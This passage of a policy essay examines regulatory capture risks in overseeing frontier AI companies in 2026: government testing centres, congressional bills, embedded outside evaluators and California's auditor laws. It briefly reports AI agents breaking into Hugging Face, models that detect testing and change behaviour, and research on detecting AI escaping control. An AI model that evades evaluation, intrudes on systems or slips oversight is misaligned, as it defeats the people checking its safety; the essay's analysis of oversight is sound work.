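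Nobody has measured *p*. No institute is publicly known to have softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders rarely see the test results, so they would struggle to detect this.

Refusing access may also be riskier for American companies than the agreements suggest. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other partners, and says this creates no compulsory licensing (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. After seeing this, a company might hesitate to turn away the government's testers.

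### Staff, pay and joint research

The institutes recruit from the companies they test. According to Transformer's July article, the American centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, also came from OpenAI. Staff also leave to join these companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025.

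Staff move between the institutes and AI companies, but these moves don't show that anyone has been lenient towards a past or future employer. Leniency was detectable in the patent study because there were more than a million decisions to compare. The American centre has done about 40 evaluations, which would be about eight for each of its five partner companies if divided evenly, and most of the results are secret.

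Evidence on pay is thin as well. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies, drawn by pay that universities cannot match. Government institutes presumably have the same trouble, but without salary records nobody can say how large the pay gap is for the people they hire. A large gap would make a later job at an AI company more tempting, but it would also mean that the institutes' staff had already turned down a lot of money, so they may care less about pay than most people in their field.

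The American agreements also cover joint research. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre, it called the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*). Hatheway concludes that the centre's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

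Hatheway bases that conclusion on how the centre is organised and does not identify a test result that industry changed. Joint research carries a more specific risk, because evaluators who helped a company design a safeguard will later have to judge whether it works. Japan's nuclear regulators showed how reluctant officials can be to find fault with something they have already approved. An institute could reduce the risk by assigning research and testing to different people, but a small one may have only two or three specialists in a subject.

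### Lobbying and public opposition

Olson's theory predicts that a handful of AI companies will organise and the public will not, but American voters have not entirely behaved this way. In one exit poll in November 2026, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed about 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

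Data centres are unusually easy to organise around, though, because people who live near one may face higher electricity bills and already know their neighbours. The wording of a report on whether a model could help make a biological weapon affects everybody a little, and very few people will ever see it. Public anger may therefore persuade Congress to create a regulator but have little effect on the regulator's daily decisions.

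The best-known early research on industry influence over American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned cultural capture through the companies' high status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

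The interviews help in deciding what to look for, but they record what a small group of experts believed, and the number who named a channel does not measure its strength. The study also did not trace a particular policy to a particular company's efforts, which Carpenter and Moss's test would require. The interviews took place before most of the events that matter for the American centre.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined documents instead of opinions. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out very short submissions and mass mailings. They then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. One worry about such comments is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The study tested this by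 comparing how much evidence each group cited in comments of the same length. In simplified form, the equation was:

log *C* = 1.389 + *b* + 1.261*w*

*C* is the expected number of citations, and *w* is how far the logarithm of the comment's word count is above average. *b* is zero for businesses, 0.510 for trade associations, 0.842 for civil society groups and 0.876 for universities. A business would therefore cite about 4 sources in a comment of average length, a trade association 6.7, a civil society group 9.3 and a university 9.6. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

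Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments do not support the idea that companies capture regulators through this route alone.

This is good evidence against one kind of information capture, but few citations can also be a sign that officials depend on companies for information. A company describing its own unreleased model may have no public source to cite, and officials may have no way to check what it tells them. Companies can also leave formal evidence to their trade associations, which cited laws at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Public comments are also where outsiders are strongest. When a company and a government institute discuss a test result, there is no public file where a university could reply.

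### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been acting director since.

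In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

The centre also had little say in the year's most important decision about a model. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to suspend it. But in Transformer's account, the main participants were presidential aides, cabinet members and several business leaders. Anthropic restored access after nearly three weeks of informal negotiation.

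In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that officials will change or withhold its findings to suit the technology industry.

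### Industry capture or political control?

The centre's staff do not appear to have been captured, since they kept testing models while officials above them stopped publication. Any capture would have to be among the people above them. The administration's first AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors, and Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council. In September the president and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relied mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

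Other facts fit political control better. An industry in charge of policy would not have had its newest models blocked, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The companies also disagreed with one another. Meta's chief executive reportedly told the president in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

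A third possibility is that some companies used the government against a competitor, as railways once did against trucks. Business leaders were involved in the dispute over Anthropic's models, which fits this explanation, but Transformer does not say who they were or which side they took.

The unpublished reports would be the best evidence. If officials withheld unfavourable findings about every American company, that would suggest they were protecting the industry. If they withheld only those about companies the president favoured, political control would be more likely. Letters and meeting records could show whether any company asked for publication to stop. A change of president would also provide evidence, because a policy that depended on one president should then change, while an industry with strong influence over the centre would try to keep the reports secret under either party.

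Political control better explains the published facts, but it could make capture easier later. A company that wanted to influence an independent centre would have to persuade its technical staff, its director and perhaps Congress. If the White House runs the centre informally, a few people whom the companies already know can redirect it.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on any of this, but members have proposed several bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Two narrower bills would give powers to the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, and to the Department of Homeland Security.

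| Bill | Who would check the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders, but no binding safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
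| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies would report incidents | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the first three that now has sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test a company's models before internal use and before release. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Most of this would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. The sponsors say that states could still adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

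Some of these powers could be worth little if the regulator lacks resources. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, but lets the company go ahead if the government misses the deadline. An agency with too few testers would approve models by default, even if no one had captured it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that compulsory testing by the Commerce Department's centre would bind companies only as far as the centre had the capacity to do it.

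The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

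AI companies have tried to influence these laws. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if a court found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that business interests had won out over the company's concern for safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. The draft is a deliberate attempt by industry to shape the law, but it is also ordinary lobbying, and it has not yet changed any law.

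Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar clause about catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). Such clauses protect companies from informal pressure like that of June 2026. But they would also prevent other federal agencies from stepping in if the one with authority became too friendly to the industry.

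Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of legislation. But the president said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### The case for working inside the companies

Supporters of placing government evaluators inside AI companies can reply that nobody can properly judge a frontier model from outside. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how well outsiders could use public information alone, such as users' transcripts and records of internet traffic, to detect an AI system escaping human control. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 experts, and concluded that such monitoring was worth building but could not reliably detect a loss of control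 in time. Much of the most useful evidence is in the companies' private logs.

Outside tests can also mislead because some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's internal workings and training records does not solve this problem, according to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). An evaluator inside the company could at least see how the model behaves when employees use it for real work. Legal powers would help, since the private assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 cannot read its internal messages and may speak freely only with approved employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

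The reply is convincing about access but less so about permanent postings, because an evaluator with a legal right of entry could visit instead. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to send in government auditors, which would not require anyone to stay. Visitors would be less likely to adopt the company's outlook, but they would learn its systems more slowly and could miss a model that employees began using between visits. There are only about five leading developers, so the government could afford a small resident team at each, plus visitors who check the residents' work.

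### Terms of the posting

Evaluators need months to learn a company's systems but may later stop noticing faults. Staggering their terms would help with both problems. If three evaluators each stayed for 18 months and one was replaced every six months, the team would always include a newcomer and two people with at least six months' experience. Moving evaluators straight to a rival developer would be riskier than moving restaurant inspectors between restaurants, because the evaluators would know the first company's secrets. They could work at headquarters in between.

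The SAFE AI Act would put the evaluators under the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. In March 2026 the department opened an office in San Francisco to help AI companies export their products, and the department now also helps them sell to the government (MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*). Some lawmakers have considered moving the evaluators' centre to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has its own supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move there might only replace one tie to the industry with another. Within the agency, evaluators should send their findings to people who do not also manage relations with the company, because some of the New York Fed staff who managed relations with a bank protected it from their own colleagues.

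The events of June 2026 show that officials can easily stop publication when no law requires it. The British institute's findings sometimes reach the public through documents that the companies write, which lets each company choose the wording. Congress could require the regulator to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to explain why to a congressional committee.

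Rules on later employment are the hardest to design because there are so few possible employers. A ban on joining the company an evaluator had examined would still allow a move to a rival, and an evaluator who hoped to join a rival might be too harsh instead of too lenient. A ban covering every leading developer would remove both temptations but would put off good candidates who expected to return to the industry. The government could pay evaluators while they wait out the ban. If ten left each year and each received $200,000 for a one-year wait, the annual cost would be $2 million. That is a fifth of the American centre's current annual allocation, but only 2% of the $100 million a year that a House draft proposed for it in June 2026.

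## Outside evaluators and industry-funded AI standards bodies

While Congress debated who should inspect AI companies, the companies began letting in private inspectors they chose. Two designs for inspection gained support in 2026. One puts people from outside organisations to work inside AI companies, and the other would create a body like FINRA, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Both could give the companies a say in who checks them. Under that arrangement, many pollution auditors in Gujarat filed false reports.

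### Desks, badges and laptops

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. As a first step, he proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, including "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops" (quoted in Townhall). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

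Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). The FAA had the same problem when Boeing chose what to tell it about MCAS. An evaluator who can read the company's own files is more likely to notice when a change described as minor is a major one.

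Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access within a day. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its safeguards, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and ask it a narrow question without breaking the accord.

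### What the evaluators may see and publish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In October it became the first group to get the full access Amodei had described. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

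Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have given ground. METR also keeps the team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other research projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

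Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four firms may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems if an assessment requires it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

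Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may demand that Apollo remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, but no record of this survived, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

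thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since a four-month project with selected records is closer to a visit than a posting. The evaluators will at least leave before they get too used to the place.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic but cannot make the company do anything, which is almost the reverse of a bank examiner's position. It questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its willingness to criticise the company will face a harder test if it thinks the risk is high.

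Companies can also limit an evaluation by allowing too little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, as NPR reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

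### Who pays

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic's other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a very different arrangement. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models from inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, or 20 times what the American government's testing centre receives. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture has a separate deal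 to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, so a harsh report could put both sources of income at risk.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture evidently does have such business. Anthropic says that the work is urgent, that no settled system exists for funding it, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but the contract is supposed to last five years.

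Even an evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies depends on them. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies so that they could keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has heard the same from evaluators and asked what they avoid saying so that the companies will let them back in.

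### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes both OpenAI's and the fired employees' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believed the real reason was his warnings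 that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Its statement, printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations on outside evaluators and on keeping models easy to monitor. METR declined to comment.

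OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Companies have to protect their secrets, and an employee who raises real concerns can also break the rules. But the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if they were justified. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less than the rules allow.

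The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened, and METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements in November. A written list of what employees may discuss with evaluators would help both sides. According to Clubic, Anthropic goes further and encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

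### California's evaluator laws

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers might reveal which methods of checking work best, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, much as Countrywide moved to a different bank regulator when its old ones scrutinised it too closely. Ball included safeguards against this.

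California adopted a version of the idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 lets the state give official credentials to "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a registry for anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law, and from 2029 nobody may sell such an audit in California without registering. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

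An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the previous 12 months. This rule covers people who come from the developer, but the temptation in the patent study came from the hope of a later job, and an AI auditor could have the same hope.

The larger limitation is that neither law requires developers to be audited, though an audit may reduce their legal liability. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out parts of both laws sooner. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

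Newsom also appointed four experts, who recommended much stronger measures in November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that under their proposals, the state would set the minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

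The group also addressed the auditors' independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The experts only asked California to consider having officials assign auditors to developers, though given the results in Gujarat, this may matter more than anything else on the list. They also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees, but it would fund a public computing project and would not change who pays the auditor.

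Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Companies that invite evaluators voluntarily may cooperate better, but they can also stop inviting them, and the most careless developers are the least likely to invite any.

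### A FINRA for AI

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who studies AI governance, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI under federal supervision. Google's June policy framework adopted the FINRA structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded standards body and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new body would report to the SEC, as FINRA does.

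Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States, as Axios describes in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Thirty days would be just enough for the 20 business days that evaluators say they often need. Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

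*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the plan. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. He is right to want one, because companies that like a voluntary scheme have little reason to replace it quickly.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for an industry-funded standards body. The body would cover developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models now on the market meet. Its staff would examine a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule. The supervisor could also request a rule by a deadline, and write one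 itself if the body failed to respond adequately.

A levy on the companies that supply computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion in annual spending, for example, would raise $100 million, enough to employ 100 engineers at the $1 million a year Thomas thinks each would cost. A developer that bought a fifth of the computing power would contribute up to $20 million, and could withhold that money from an examiner it disliked only by giving up the computing power too.

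Thomas proposes a private board to guard against political control. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board's members. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups.

That last rule could slowly undo the others. On a board with FINRA's current 12 public and 10 industry members, five industry members voting together could block any independent candidate. The independents could block candidates too, but the industry members would probably know more about each candidate's views, much as brokerage firms know more than their customers about arbitrators. Over several rounds of appointments, the industry members would tend to screen out the strictest candidates. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy,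 2026) describes a related worry about FINRA, "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift. A supervisor could reduce the danger by appointing some of the independent members, but that would bring back some political control.

Thomas also expects members to support enforcement because each will want the body to scrutinise its rivals. This could work, but with so few members, companies might instead go easy on one another to avoid retaliation. They could also use the rules against competitors, as the railways used truck regulation. Companies would have a stronger reason to cooperate if an accident at one hurt them all, as it does for nuclear operators. The Hugging Face break-in damaged trust in the whole industry, but a company can still win customers from a rival that has an accident.

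Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as "safe", that companies fund shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of serving the public do the evaluations. Companies would commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would remove much of the pressure on evaluators, though neutral funding is hard to find. Even METR, which takes no money from the companies, has faced complaints about its donors.

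The standards body Hassabis proposed does not yet exist. The White House was still reviewing the Treasury plan in July, but in September it announced the voluntary accord. In October CNBC called the accord the closest thing the industry had to a set of standards. Its signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which leaves the companies to write rules without the supervisor Thomas thought essential.

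### Would the rules keep rivals out?

Critics of these plans use "capture" for two accusations. One is that large AI companies are shaping the rules from the start to exclude competitors. The other is that evaluators who begin independent will later come to favour the companies. A very strict evaluator would disprove the charge of favouritism, but its audits might still shut out small developers.

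Townhall reports that in September David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and called their proposals a possible "bid for regulatory capture". In July he had said that a self-regulatory body was better than direct government regulation. His antitrust complaint is about Amodei's second step, in which companies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Companies that agree to slow down may also compete less, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would need government support to be legal.

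A firm's request for regulation does not show that it is acting in good faith. After Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Stigler had already answered this question with his theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

AI rules would most plausibly exclude rivals by imposing fixed costs. A full evaluation costing $20 million would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt. Thomas adds that anyone training a model above the threshold already spends so much on computing power that membership would cost little by comparison.

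This reply is good for now but may weaken. Dean Ball warns that a fixed threshold will cover more and more small companies as the technology advances. Thomas would therefore let the threshold change, but would have the government supervisor set it because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder case. The Townhall column argues that an approval process would hurt Meta's open models most. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would write the rules for open-weight models so that competitors with closed models would not control those rules. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote on them.

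Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation despite accusations of capture, and that it adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The second point is partly persuasive, because a burden that only one company bears does not protect it from competitors. But Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other leading companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) makes them one of five principles for legislation.

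The companies' motives matter less than the terms they push for. A developer trying to exclude rivals would want a threshold just below the size of its rivals' next models, high fixed costs, and legal protection for companies that comply. California's laws offer a little of that protection, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported them. But OpenAI endorsed them only on the day Newsom signed them, so its support is weak evidence that it shaped them.

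### METR's ties to Anthropic

Sacks also said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not fully answer him, because a person can invest in Anthropic without working there. The Townhall column names two Anthropic investors who also fund AI safety groups, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, but does not show how much of METR's money came from either.

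The effect of such a tie is hard to predict. An investor would profit from a favourable report, but someone who gives money to prevent AI disasters may want a severe one. METR could answer much of the charge by publishing each donor's share of its income, any investments each donor holds in AI companies, and a list of staff with close personal or financial ties to Anthropic.

Researchers could also test for favouritism directly, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A second evaluator could examine the same records METR used at each company. If METR favoured Anthropic, the second evaluator would find that METR had missed more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A list of donors alone could not show whether their interests had affected the work.

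### Choosing, paying and checking the evaluators

The Gujarat reforms assigned auditors, pooled their fees and repeated their measurements, and a state board could punish polluters. The AI arrangements meet these conditions unevenly.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | None in the agreement |
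| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None in the agreement |
| California's 2026 laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Registers auditors and gives some official credentials |
| California experts' proposals | Possibly the state | The developer | Could revoke an auditor's licence or shut down a model |
| Thomas's self-regulatory body | The body, using its own staff | Computing suppliers, through a levy | Could overrule the body and punish developers |

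Thomas's plan comes closest on paper, but it would need a new law to take full effect. METR's arrangement is already running and avoids direct payment, but Anthropic can decide not to continue it. The state could remove that threat by assigning evaluators, although it would have few to choose from, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and six of them are at Anthropic. Moving evaluators between companies would also make developers more protective of their secrets. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because METR may also work for competitors.

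Repeat checks are the easiest of these conditions to add, because a second team can analyse the same saved records. But two honest teams may disagree about an AI model more often than two engineers measuring the same chimney. Suppose honest teams disagree on 20% of questions, and a lenient evaluator disagrees with an honest one on 40%. Over ten questions, the lenient evaluator would produce about four disagreements instead of two, which could easily be chance. Over 100 questions, it would produce about 40 instead of 20, which would be very unlikely if both teams were honest. The checks would therefore have to compare many small judgements, because a single verdict on whether a model is safe would give little evidence of leniency.

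California's legislators could try this when they return on 7 December. The state could assign evaluators for some audits, let developers choose them for the rest, and pay a second team to recheck a random sample from both groups.
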